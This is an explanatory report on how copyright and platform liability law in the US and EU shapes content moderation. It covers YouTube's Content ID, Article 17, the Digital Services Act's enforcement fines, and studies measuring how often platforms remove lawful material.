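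Urban and colleagues suspected that services tend to move from automated takedowns to filters as the volume of notices grows, but they had too few cases to be sure.

### YouTube and Viacom

YouTube started in 2005, and Google bought it the following year for $1.65 billion in stock. Viacom, which owned Paramount Pictures and Comedy Central, negotiated with Google without success, and in February 2007 it sent YouTube a takedown notice for 100,000 videos. It sued in March, claiming that users had uploaded almost 160,000 unauthorised clips of its programmes and that these had drawn more than 1.5 billion views, as eWeek reported.

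The two sides disagreed about why YouTube wasn't filtering more. Viacom (2007) alleged in its complaint that YouTube was withholding filters to make copyright owners grant it licences on favourable terms. It cited a newspaper report from the previous month in which YouTube's chief executive, Chad Hurley, said the site would filter an owner's material once it had a licence from that owner. In a later court filing, YouTube denied ever withholding Audible Magic's technology because an owner refused to grant it a licence. Google also said it went "well above and beyond" what the law required, according to Internet News' *Google Says Viacom Suit 'Threatens Expression'*.

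In October 2007, seven months after Viacom sued, YouTube launched the video-matching system that became Content ID. Copyright owners supply reference copies of their works, and the software compares uploads with these copies. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect advertising revenue from it, or leave it alone.

The lawsuit concerned about 79,000 clips that appeared on YouTube between 2005 and 2008, including some from other plaintiffs such as the English Premier League. The trial judge thought a jury could find that YouTube had "welcomed" infringing uploads. He still ruled for YouTube in 2010, because it had promptly removed the clips it received notices about.

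In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc* (2012), the Second Circuit agreed on appeal that a host loses the safe harbour only if it knows about specific infringing items. The judges reasoned that a host can't promptly remove something it can't identify. They applied the same limit to red-flag knowledge, which exists when the host knows facts that would make a specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. They also held that converting uploads to another format, playing them and recommending related videos counted as storing material for users, so YouTube's automated processing didn't disqualify it from the safe harbour.

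A financial adviser to Google had estimated that more than 60 percent of YouTube's content was "premium" copyrighted material and that owners had authorised only a tenth of it, according to the law firm Fenwick. This was evidence that YouTube knew about infringement in general, but it didn't prove that the company knew of any particular infringing clip. However, in 2006 one of YouTube's founders had listed well-known shows on the site, described some of the material as "blatantly infringing" and left it up for the time being. Because of evidence like this, the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge, who ruled for YouTube again in 2013. The parties settled the following year.

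The Second Circuit's rule gives a host a reason not to look too closely at its content. If an employee recognises a pirated episode while browsing the site, the host has a duty to remove it, but a manager's general knowledge that much of the site is pirated creates no such duty. However, the court also said that deliberately avoiding knowledge of a specific infringement can count as knowledge.

### Why YouTube built a filter

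Section 512 alone can't explain Content ID, because it applied to all 29 services in the interview study and most had no filter. The danger of falling outside the safe harbour explains more. If the 79,000 clips had all come from different works and a court had awarded the maximum for each, the damages would have been almost $12 billion, about seven times what Google paid for YouTube. A real award would probably have been far smaller, partly because many clips can come from one work. But Google put the cost of developing Content ID at about $60 million, so the filter would have paid for itself by making a $1 billion loss in a future lawsuit six percentage points less likely.

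YouTube also had to decide whether to install a filter five years before the Second Circuit explained what counted as knowledge of infringement. Another service that had installed one told Urban and colleagues that the DMCA didn't require it, but that the remaining legal risk was "potentially catastrophic". Such uncertainty can lead a firm to spend more than the law requires.

Advertising revenue, rather than fear of damages, explains why YouTube gave copyright owners the option of earning money from matched videos. A filter that only blocks videos loses their audience, while Content ID can keep a video up and give the owner a reason to tolerate it. One large owner had a dedicated team that blocked copies competing with its own sales, collected revenue from borderline uses and left many fan videos alone. A rival video site complained that it couldn't host wedding videos with copyrighted songs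 in the background, whereas YouTube could.

Pressure from copyright owners can also lead a service to filter, even if it is following the law. Urban and colleagues describe a music site they call SoundLocker, relying mostly on its chief executive's recollection. Musicians used the site to distribute their own work, but some users uploaded other people's. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, sent notices to both SoundLocker and Google. SoundLocker said it complied with every notice, but in 2011 Google suspended the advertising account that provided SoundLocker's income.

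SoundLocker asked the RIAA what it wanted, and the RIAA's requests included unlimited power to delete files and the use of the Audible Magic filter. SoundLocker agreed, although the filter cost a third of its advertising revenue. It dropped the filter in mid-2013 to save money, after concluding that the fee was "just an RIAA tax". Within months the RIAA was sending Google as many as 18,000 takedown requests a week about the site, and Google cancelled the account again, with $400,000 still unpaid. SoundLocker then reinstated the filter at a steep discount, but by then agents for smaller labels were complaining too, and Google refused to restore the account. The site later dropped the filter again and is now a fraction of its former size.

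Larger firms could win concessions for doing more than the law required. In 2011 five major internet providers agreed to send customers up to six warnings about file sharing, although section 512 didn't require them to act on notices about material that merely crossed their networks. In return, the copyright owners agreed to limit the number of notices they sent. For one provider, the number fell from about a million a year to around 100,000.

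In *The Rise of the Robo Notice*, Karaganis and Urban (2015) argue that a service's concessions depended mainly on its bargaining power. Small services sometimes handed over control of takedowns, while larger ones tried to keep it, in some cases by installing filters. The most plausible explanation for YouTube's filter is that the risk of damages made some kind of filter worth having and advertising made this particular design profitable. The contribution of Viacom's suit is less clear, because Hurley was already talking about filters a month before it.

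Filters also gave large services an advantage over small ones. A medium-sized file host paid Audible Magic $10,000 to $12,000 a month in 2011, and another service estimated its cost at $25,000. Both still had to connect the software to their own systems and handle users' appeals. One music service feared that large companies would "close the gate behind them" by supporting rules that made filters compulsory. Copyright owners had little sympathy, and one dismissed such complaints as a "pirate theory of innovation", in which a service grows through infringement until owners have to license it.

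Trademark law is a rough comparison, because it has no statutory safe harbour like section 512, only a general standard developed by judges. According to the legal scholar Goodyear, platforms have still set up takedown procedures for trademarks, and several offer brand owners extra tools. But fewer than half of the platforms he examined appeared to have counter-notices or policies on repeat infringers. Without detailed legislation, platforms may be willing to build a complaints system but less willing to give accused users a way to respond.

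### Section 230 and moderation without liability

US platforms face a much lighter rule for defamation and most other harms. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a New York ruling against Prodigy, an online service that faced liability for a user's defamatory post partly because it moderated its message boards, so a service that never moderated would have been safer. Section 230 removed that disincentive to moderate and also protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith.

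The immunity applies even after a complaint. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), anonymous posts falsely linked a man to T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. He complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. A federal appeals court held that he couldn't sue the company over the posts. The judges worried that liability after notice would lead services to delete whatever anyone complained about. Many services later told Urban and colleagues that they did much the same under section 512.

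Section 230 doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property or, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Platforms still aren't liable for most other unlawful posts.

Large platforms have employed thousands of moderators to deal with posts they couldn't be sued over, whereas the firm in the earlier chatbot example installed no filter when it had no liability. The example left out what the firm itself may lose from harmful outputs. If each bad output cost the firm more than about $16 in lost users or advertising, it would choose the moderate filter even with no liability.

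Advertisers can impose much larger losses than that. In 2017 AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and other companies suspended advertising on YouTube after newspapers reported that ads had appeared beside extremist videos. YouTube responded by tightening its rules on which videos could carry ads. Many advertisers also left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and cut its moderation staff, though the cuts were probably only one of the reasons. Musk said the following summer that advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

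Users can also push a platform towards removing less. Several services in the interview study examined doubtful copyright notices carefully because their business depended on users' goodwill. One asked senders to withdraw notices that seemed to target fair use, because it wanted to be "a fine upstanding member of the Internet community". If the sender refused, the service removed the material anyway to avoid liability.

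None of this is a clean test of what platforms do without liability, because the largest ones also operate in countries with stricter laws, and members of Congress have repeatedly threatened to weaken section 230.

Platforms have the least commercial reason to protect a victim who is neither a valued customer nor someone advertisers notice. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after an ex-boyfriend allegedly used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick said Grindr had done nothing useful about roughly 100 complaints. Section 230 barred most of his claims, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019.

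Copyright owners are in a similar position when they cannot sue anyone. Extremist videos drive advertisers away, but free episodes of popular shows attract viewers, which may be why YouTube's early managers were slow to remove some of these episodes. A chatbot user who asks for song lyrics and gets them has no reason to complain. A developer that could not be sued would have little commercial reason to block the lyrics, unless it wanted a licence from the publisher.

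## What changed when European law added duties to the safe harbour?

In 2000 the European Union adopted a safe harbour much like section 512. It has kept that protection for most hosts, but later laws added duties. They made some platforms liable for failing to filter copyrighted works, set deadlines for removing illegal posts, and required the largest services to show that their moderation works.

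### The E-Commerce Directive

Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host isn't liable for users' material if it doesn't know the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. It can also owe damages if it knows facts that make the illegality apparent. The exemption covers defamation, hate speech and counterfeit goods as well as copyright. A European host that ignored a complaint like Zeran's could therefore lose its protection, while AOL kept its immunity.

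The directive didn't prescribe a form for complaints or require a counter-notice procedure. A host that deleted everything anyone complained about was safe from liability, and in many countries users had no formal way to object.

The directive also forbids member states to impose a general monitoring duty, an obligation to check everything users post. SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for musicians, asked a court to make the social network Netlog filter all its users' uploads for SABAM's music. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that national courts couldn't order such a filter, which would have run indefinitely at Netlog's expense. In a 2019 case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court allowed a narrower order requiring Facebook to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones that it could recognise without making a fresh legal judgment.

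General knowledge of piracy matters more in Europe than it did in the Viacom case. In 2021 the Court of Justice, applying the older copyright rules, held that a platform could itself infringe copyright if it knew that users were generally posting protected works illegally and didn't take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. The court added that using detection software doesn't by itself disqualify a platform from the exemption.

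### Article 17 and the duty to block

Record companies complained that the exemption weakened their bargaining position with YouTube, because users would upload songs whether or not YouTube paid for a licence. The EU responded with Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, which made large sharing platforms directly liable for infringing uploads. The article applies to services that store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users and organise and promote it for profit. It does not cover online marketplaces, private cloud storage or non-profit encyclopedias.

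A platform without a licence avoids liability only if it can show that it:

- made its best efforts to get one;
- made its best efforts, by the professional standards of the industry, to keep out specific works that owners had given it the information to identify;
- removed works promptly after a substantiated notice, and made its best efforts to stop them from returning.

The best-efforts duty resembles a negligence rule, except that the platform has to prove it was careful. What counts as best efforts depends on the platform's size and audience, the type of works, and the cost of suitable tools. A service less than three years old with turnover below €10 million only has to seek licences and act on notices. If it passes five million monthly visitors, it must also try to prevent repeat uploads. These concessions spare a start-up the fixed cost of a filter for at most three years.

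Article 17 also forbids platforms from blocking lawful uploads, including quotations, reviews and parodies. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the blocking duties, arguing that platforms could comply only by screening every upload in advance, which would inevitably block lawful speech.

In April 2022 the Court agreed that platforms with many uploads would need automatic filters and that this restricted freedom of expression, but it upheld Article 17 because of its protections for lawful uploads. The Court said that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material is incompatible with those protections, and that platforms can't be required to block material if they would have to make an independent legal assessment to know it was unlawful. Platforms can therefore use filters to block full copies of a listed film, but they may have to leave a doubtful parody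 up until the owner sends a notice explaining why it infringes.

The Court didn't set an acceptable error rate, so the limit in practice depends on national law. German law protects an upload that combines less than half of a work with other material, if the borrowed part is very short or the user has marked the use as lawful. A very short use is at most 15 seconds of audio or video, or 160 characters of text, and it can't earn significant revenue.

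The film student in the section 512 example used 40 seconds of a three-minute song in a video essay. The clip is too long to count as a very short use, so a German platform whose filter matched it would have to let the student mark it as lawful. The video would then normally stay online while the platform considered any complaint from the publisher, and the platform wouldn't be liable in the meantime, whereas under section 512 the video would come down first.

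German law also requires the platform to temporarily exclude anyone who repeatedly claims other people's works as their own. A person who makes such a false claim deliberately or carelessly can owe damages. This liability partly resembles the charge for failed notices that De Chiara and colleagues recommended, but it covers false claims of ownership rather than every mistaken notice.

### Germany's deadlines and fines

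Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in full effect from January 2018, covered hate speech, threats and defamation on social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts and usually seven days to remove other unlawful ones. It also had to publish reports on how it handled complaints. Companies faced fines of up to €50 million.

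Under the justice ministry's guidelines, the authorities would impose fines for systematic failures, such as a poor complaints procedure, but not for a single missed post. In 2019 they fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete count of the complaints it had received.

The law originally set no penalty for removing lawful posts and gave their authors no way to appeal, so networks had a reason to delete posts they were unsure about. Germany added an appeal procedure in 2021.

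In August 2017, weeks after the German parliament passed the law, Facebook announced a second moderation centre in Germany with about 500 staff. The law was probably one reason, but Facebook had already announced in May that it would add 3,000 moderators worldwide.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act replaced most of the German law in 2024. It applies to all kinds of illegal content but leaves Article 17's special copyright rules in place. The European Commission explained in a question-and-answer paper that the Act keeps the liability exemptions and the ban on general monitoring.

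Suppose the student's video is on a site that Article 17 doesn't cover. The publisher sends an electronic notice explaining where the video is and why it is illegal. If a careful host could see that the video is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the notice gives the host knowledge of the illegality, and the host risks liability if it leaves the video up.

If the host removes the video or makes it harder to find, it must send the student a statement of reasons that identifies the law or site rule involved, the facts, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal. The requirement covers removals under a site's own rules as well as the law, which matters because platforms often delete illegal posts for breaking their terms of service.

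The student then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and a computer can't decide the complaint alone. A publisher whose notice the platform rejected can complain too. Either can then go to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days. Its decision isn't binding. The platform generally pays the body's fee, even if it wins the case. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, opened in 2024, charging platforms €95 per case. Users can also seek compensation for breaches of the rules, according to EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers* on the Act.

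The student no longer has to make a statement under penalty of perjury or accept the jurisdiction of an American court. However, unlike section 512, European law sets no deadline for restoring the video.

These appeals raise the platform's own loss from blocking something lawful (v in the earlier model). The effect is small if few users appeal. At €95 per case, a platform pays about one cent in fees per wrongful removal if users take one in 10,000 to an outside body. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send plainly unfounded ones. Small firms don't have to provide the appeals, but they still have to accept notices and give reasons.

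Stricter duties apply to services that about 10 percent of the EU population, or roughly 45 million people, visits each month (Peers, 2026). The European Commission supervises these services itself. Its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* included 28 services in November 2026, among them YouTube, Wikipedia and ChatGPT, which is listed as a search engine.

Each of these services must assess at least once a year how its design and operation contribute to:

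- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- harm to elections, public debate or public security;
- harm to health, children or victims of gender-based violence.

It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may mean changing its recommendations or assigning more people to moderation. An independent auditor checks its compliance every year at the company's expense. The Commission can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and add daily penalties if it doesn't comply with a decision.

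### How fines for bad process change the incentive

A platform can breach these duties without losing its liability exemption. A host with a poor complaints system may owe a fine, but it doesn't become liable for every illegal item its users have posted. In the United States, by contrast, an internet provider with a poor policy on repeat infringers can lose its safe harbour. Cox lost its safe harbour this way, which exposed it to a billion-dollar jury award.

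Suppose nobody can sue the firm in the earlier chatbot example, but a regulator will fine it unless it has at least the moderate filter. That filter costs the firm $1,100 per million requests, including lost business, so any fine above $1,100 makes the filter worthwhile if the fine is certain. A $50,000 fine wouldn't lead the firm to adopt the strict filter, because the moderate one already avoids the fine. A process fine like this has the same advantage as a clear negligence rule, and it doesn't depend on a victim discovering the harm and suing.

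The weakness is that a regulator may mistake paperwork for a working safeguard. If a $500 report would satisfy the regulator, the firm would buy the report and not install a filter.

Fear of negligence suits can discourage a firm from testing, but under the Act a large platform that doesn't measure its risks breaks the law. The platform can still gain by understating those risks, and the Commission accused companies of understating theirs in both of its first two decisions on risk assessments.

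### The enforcement record

By early December 2026, the Commission had issued three fines totalling €870 million. The first came more than two years after the duties began to apply to the largest services.

| Company and date | Fine | Main failures | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers | The Commission accepted its plan in July 2026 |
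| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | A risk assessment that underestimated illegal products | The Commission accepted its plan in October 2026 |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | Weak risk assessment and weak measures against illegal products | Its plan was due on 20 October 2026 |

The EU fined X for breaching transparency rules (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026), not for failing to remove illegal posts.

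Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own site. The Commission hired a testing organisation to buy products from the site, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). A very high share of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys were dangerous. Test purchases let a regulator judge how much a safeguard misses without finding every illegal item. Private plaintiffs would struggle to do the same.

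The AliExpress decision examined in the most detail how a company runs its moderation. According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, an account from CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre in Spain, the marketplace hadn't realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload. Its only numerical measure of moderation didn't properly show whether illegal products were appearing or coming back. Some illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and sellers could avoid checks by listing products in the wrong category. AliExpress also had too few staff checking that sellers had permission to use a brand.

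These findings cover counterfeits, which is the closest enforcement has come to intellectual property. None of the fines was for failing to filter copyrighted songs or films.

The fines were far below the legal maximum. Temu's parent company, PDD, had revenue of about $54 billion in 2024, and AliExpress's owner, Alibaba, had about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. If the 6 percent limit applies to the whole group's revenue, each fine was less than a tenth of the maximum. Officials told reporters that the limit was a maximum, not a target, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. The Commission also treated the fact that the Act was new as a reason to reduce AliExpress's fine, so later offenders may pay more.

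Several larger cases are still open. In one, the Commission preliminarily found on 3 December 2026 that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged across four annual assessments. If the finding stands, it will be strong evidence that requiring a company to report a risk each year isn't enough to make it reduce that risk. Meta also earns money from the scam advertisements it fails to catch, much as a video site can profit from undetected piracy.

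In November, the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendations, saying they could lead users into repeated videos about sadness or body image. It has also said that Temu's measures against illegal goods are inadequate, beyond the earlier problems with Temu's assessment. Rijo reported in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (2026) that Temu penalised individual stores, so a trader who ran several could keep selling from the others.

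### Have platforms changed their systems?

The clearest changes followed specific investigations. In April 2024 TikTok suspended a feature that rewarded people for watching videos, two days after the Commission opened proceedings over it. That August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the feature from the EU. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments on matters including its complaints system, with an independent trustee to check compliance.

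Meta has agreed to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge removals, and must do so within four months, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has required large platforms to provide these systems since August 2023, so Meta's users will have waited more than three years for a version the regulator accepts.

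In its action plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, X has promised to improve its advertising archive and give researchers free access to public data. The national regulators who advise the European Commission considered the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, but the Commission accepted it with clarifications (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

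There is less evidence that the Act has led platforms to hire more moderators. The largest services must report how many they have for each EU language, which at least makes cuts visible. In May 2024 the Commission questioned X after its reports showed it had cut its moderation team by almost 20 percent in about five months and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. AliExpress says it has invested substantial resources in managing risk (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026), but the Commission found its moderation understaffed.

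Temu says it has improved its risk assessment and user protection since 2024. But a separate consumer law case led to some of the visible changes to its site, including new controls on fake reviews and an end to compulsory games, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check how much the Act contributed to any of this. The Commission generally keeps the evidence it collects confidential, as Fabbri explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026). A US congressional committee released the X decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it. Temu's new plan includes measuring whether its safeguards reduce illegal listings. An interim assessment is due in four months, by late February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after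 €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

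## How much lawful material do platforms remove?

There is no reliable overall figure for how much lawful material platforms remove. To calculate one, a researcher would need a random sample of what a platform had removed and a legal opinion on each item, but removed items are usually no longer available. Researchers have instead checked the accuracy of complaints, sent hosts false complaints, uploaded material whose legal status they knew, and counted successful appeals. Their results range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent, mostly because they measured different things.

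### Complaints sent to Google

Lumen, an online archive, publishes takedown notices that Google, Twitter and a few other companies choose to share. Its files for May to October 2013 contained 108 million requests, each to remove one item. Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,826 and, with a team of law students, compared each request with the material it targeted. Almost all the requests were for Google to drop a link from its web search results, and most senders were firms or trade associations that use software to look for piracy.

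In 4.2 percent of the sample, the link clearly led to something other than the work named in the complaint. Some programs had matched keywords too loosely. A complaint about the singer Usher targeted a film called "The House of Usher", and one about the HBO series "Girls" targeted an episode of "New Girl". If the sample was representative, senders made about 4.5 million of these mistakes in six months, with an error range of 2 million to 7 million.

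A complaint that names the wrong work can still target unlawful material. One complaint named Paramount's "An Officer and a Gentleman" but linked to "Anchorman", another Paramount film. If the copy of "Anchorman" was pirated, the link Google removed didn't lead to lawful material.

A larger share of requests, 28.4 percent, raised legal doubts. The researchers also examined 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where individuals and small businesses mostly send their own complaints. The table excludes one prolific sender from that second sample.

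| Problem | Web search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| The notice was incomplete, usually because it didn't clearly identify the work or the copy | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| The use might be fair | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| The complaint might fall outside copyright law | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| The sender might not own the copyright | not given | 6.1% |
| The work was probably out of copyright | not given | 1.0% |
| All questionable requests | 28.4% | 36.8% |

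Many of these doubts are about flaws in the notice rather than whether the material was lawful. If a complaint linked to a whole page of search results, Google couldn't tell which item the sender meant, but the item may still have been pirated. The fair use figure is the best guide to how much lawful material was at risk. It mostly covers remixes, mash-ups, cover versions and ringtones. The researchers looked for features that favour fair use without analysing each case in full, so a court would probably find that some of these uses were not fair.

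The true number of flawed requests may be higher. In 26 percent of web search cases, the material had disappeared before the reviewers could see it, and they assumed the complaint was valid. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version of the research, puts the questionable share of web search requests at 31 percent.

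The sample is weak evidence about other services, however, because Google received over 99 percent of the requests and the archive doesn't include complaints to YouTube. More than two-thirds of the web search requests targeted file-sharing sites, where lawful material is probably scarcer than on a blog. Google helped fund the research but didn't review it before publication.

A woman in Sweden, whom the researchers called Ella Miller, sent more than half of the requests in the image search sample. Most sought to remove forum posts that she considered defamatory or abusive, and none concerned copyright. Including hers, 70.2 percent of the requests in the sample were questionable. Image search requests were also more likely than web search requests to affect ordinary people's speech. Even without Miller's, about 40 percent targeted social media, personal websites or blogs, compared with less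 than 1 percent in the web search sample.

Daphne Keller, who worked on removals at Google, summarises more than a dozen related studies for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. One of them, by Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, examined 9,890 links to Israeli websites that people had asked Google to remove. Two-thirds of the requests weren't about copyright, and most of those came from a single sender. Of the copyright requests, at least 88 percent targeted clear infringement and 5 percent targeted uses that were probably lawful.

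### How many bad complaints succeed?

A bad complaint does little harm if the recipient rejects it, but Google granted 97.5 percent of the requests it received, according to Karaganis and Urban, and almost none got a substantive examination. An estimated 4.2 percent of requests named the wrong work. Even if every request Google refused had been one of these, it would still have granted wrong-work requests equal to about 1.7 percent of the total, or 1.8 million in six months. These figures are rough, because a small change in the 4.2 percent estimate would change them a lot.

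Google's search engine received more than five billion requests to remove links in 2025, according to *A DMCA "Bot War"*, an article on the file-sharing news site TorrentFreak. Google removed about 54 percent of the links. It saw a problem with about 3 percent and took no action on them. Another 35 percent weren't in its index yet, so it blocked them in advance, and 8 percent were repeats.

Some senders had targeted Wikipedia entries, New York Times articles and government websites. Google usually catches such errors if the site is well known, so the errors it misses probably affect mainly small sites. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, sent more than 3.2 billion of the requests. TorrentFreak considers its requests accurate because they concentrate on a small group of pirate libraries.

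Other researchers have tested hosts by sending them deliberately false complaints. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous 19th-century political essay with ten internet providers, then complained under another name that the copies infringed copyright. The copyright had expired long before, but seven providers removed the essay.

In a smaller test, Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) with one British provider and one American one, then asked both to remove it. The British provider did so without question, but the American one first asked for the formal statements that section 512 requires, including one under penalty of perjury. Rishabh Dara later sent Indian companies increasingly unreasonable complaints. They removed some material in response to clearly invalid claims, and some that he hadn't complained about.

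The texts in the Dutch and Oxford tests were plainly out of copyright, so the law was not in doubt. The Dutch result fits the incentives that the E-Commerce Directive gave hosts. But the tests were small, and two of them are more than 20 years old. They show that a false complaint can succeed, but they don't measure how often real complaints are false.

### Automated claims on YouTube

Copyright owners made 2.5 billion claims through YouTube's Content ID filter in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which uses YouTube's own figures. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67 percent of those disputes. Owners therefore lost about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total.

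The real error rate could be much higher, because this calculation counts every undisputed claim as correct. But some of the claims that owners lost may have been valid, because an uploader wins if the owner releases the claim or doesn't reply in time, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

Few wrong claims lead to a removal. In more than 90 percent of cases, the claimant leaves the video up and collects advertising revenue from it. A wrong claim of this kind can cost the uploader money, but it isn't over-removal.

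YouTube's first figures, for early 2021, showed a similar pattern. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1 percent of copyright claims and won 60 percent of those disputes. Paul Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, read the figures as proof that the filter blocks too much. The EFF, an American digital rights group, argued that a low dispute rate doesn't show that users are content, because uploaders have no comparable platform to move to.

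In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos, which they kept private. The filter flagged 45 percent of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45 percent of the ones it should have flagged.

The first figure comes from 790 recordings of old classical music, according to a longer draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*. The compositions were out of copyright, and the performers had released the recordings under free licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. Even so, 359 of the recordings received claims from owners. The second figure comes from 4,000 copyrighted recordings of all genres, of which the filter missed 1,814.

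When the matching software flagged one of the copyrighted recordings, it identified the right work 97.9 percent of the time. With classical music, it usually recognised the piece but mistook the performance for someone else's recording. The economists trace most of the errors to the information that copyright owners supply. For example, YouTube doesn't ask owners when a copyright expires, so claims can continue after it has expired.

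The 45 percent figure for wrong claims comes from a test of classical music and doesn't apply to YouTube as a whole. Classical music is an unusually hard case because many orchestras record the same piece and their recordings sound alike. The test also left out fair use, which is harder for software to judge than whether a copyright has expired.

Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012. Four years later, 40.8 percent were gone, and copyright notices accounted for about a third of the removals. Many of the parodies should have qualified for a copyright exception, but no one can say how many removals were mistakes without a ruling on each one.

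### What platforms fail to remove

Content ID's 1,814 misses show that a filter can block too much and too little at the same time. It flagged about 90 percent of recordings from the major labels but only about half of those from smaller labels. Small labels often lack direct access to the system, though some may have chosen not to use it or not to enforce their rights. Better ownership records could reduce both kinds of error without making the filter stricter.

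Adalytics, an advertising research firm, found unauthorised films and television shows on YouTube with a combined total of more than 250 million views, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*. More than 200,000 people had watched Disney's "Lilo & Stitch" on YouTube within days of its release in May 2025. YouTube replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year. Neither number shows what share of pirated uploads Content ID misses.

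Removing an illegal post achieves little if most of its audience has already seen it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) found this problem on several platforms.

Researchers study under-removal less than over-removal. Keller notes that many of the studies on her list came from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. She hopes for more data from copyright owners, people suing for defamation and others harmed by online material. The researchers' interests affect what their studies can find, though they don't make the numbers wrong. A test with false complaints, for instance, can't detect a host that ignores valid ones. The Content ID audit is more balanced because it checked for both over-removal and under-removal.

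### Laws on hate speech and sex trafficking

In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed about 21 percent of the posts that users reported under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, YouTube about 27 percent and Twitter about 11 percent, according to the companies' own reports. Critics had expected the law's deadlines and fines to cause mass deletions, but these networks did not delete everything users reported. The reports don't show how many of the deleted posts were lawful, and Facebook's count was incomplete.

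A much higher estimate comes from the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. In 2023 it collected comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Lawyers who reviewed them judged more than 98 percent of the German comments lawful.

The German law did not necessarily cause that 98 percent of deletions. The commenter, the page owner or the platform could have deleted any of these comments, and platforms ban a lot of lawful content, such as spam. The lawful share was also very high in France and Sweden, which had no comparable law in force.

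FOSTA, a 2018 US law, narrowed section 230 for sex trafficking claims and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. Within days of the vote in Congress, Craigslist closed its personal ads, saying it couldn't take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist who had found clients through Craigslist, could no longer advertise there and joined a lawsuit challenging the law.

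FOSTA probably caused Craigslist to close its personals section, given the timing and the company's explanation. There is no count of the lawful and unlawful ads that disappeared, so the over-removal rate is unknown. Other changes in 2018 are harder to attribute to the law. The authorities seized Backpage, a leading site for sex ads, shortly before the president signed the bill. Tumblr banned most adult images that December, but Apple had just removed its app over child abuse material.

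By early 2021, federal prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new criminal provision, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Fear of liability alone had led websites to close entire sections.

### Europe's database of removals

Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest platforms must send a public database copies of the statements of reasons they give users. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million of these statements, submitted by eight large platforms over four months from September 2023.

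The database is far bigger than anything earlier researchers had, but it can't show how much lawful material the platforms removed. It doesn't contain the posts themselves, so outsiders can't judge whether a decision was right. It does record details such as the date, the type of content and the ground for the decision, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) used several of these to study moderation during an election.

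*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) discusses research which found that more than 99.8 percent of the statements cite a breach of the platform's own terms instead of the law. The share of posts that were lawful may be lower, because a platform's own rules also cover many illegal posts and are easier to apply than laws that differ between countries.

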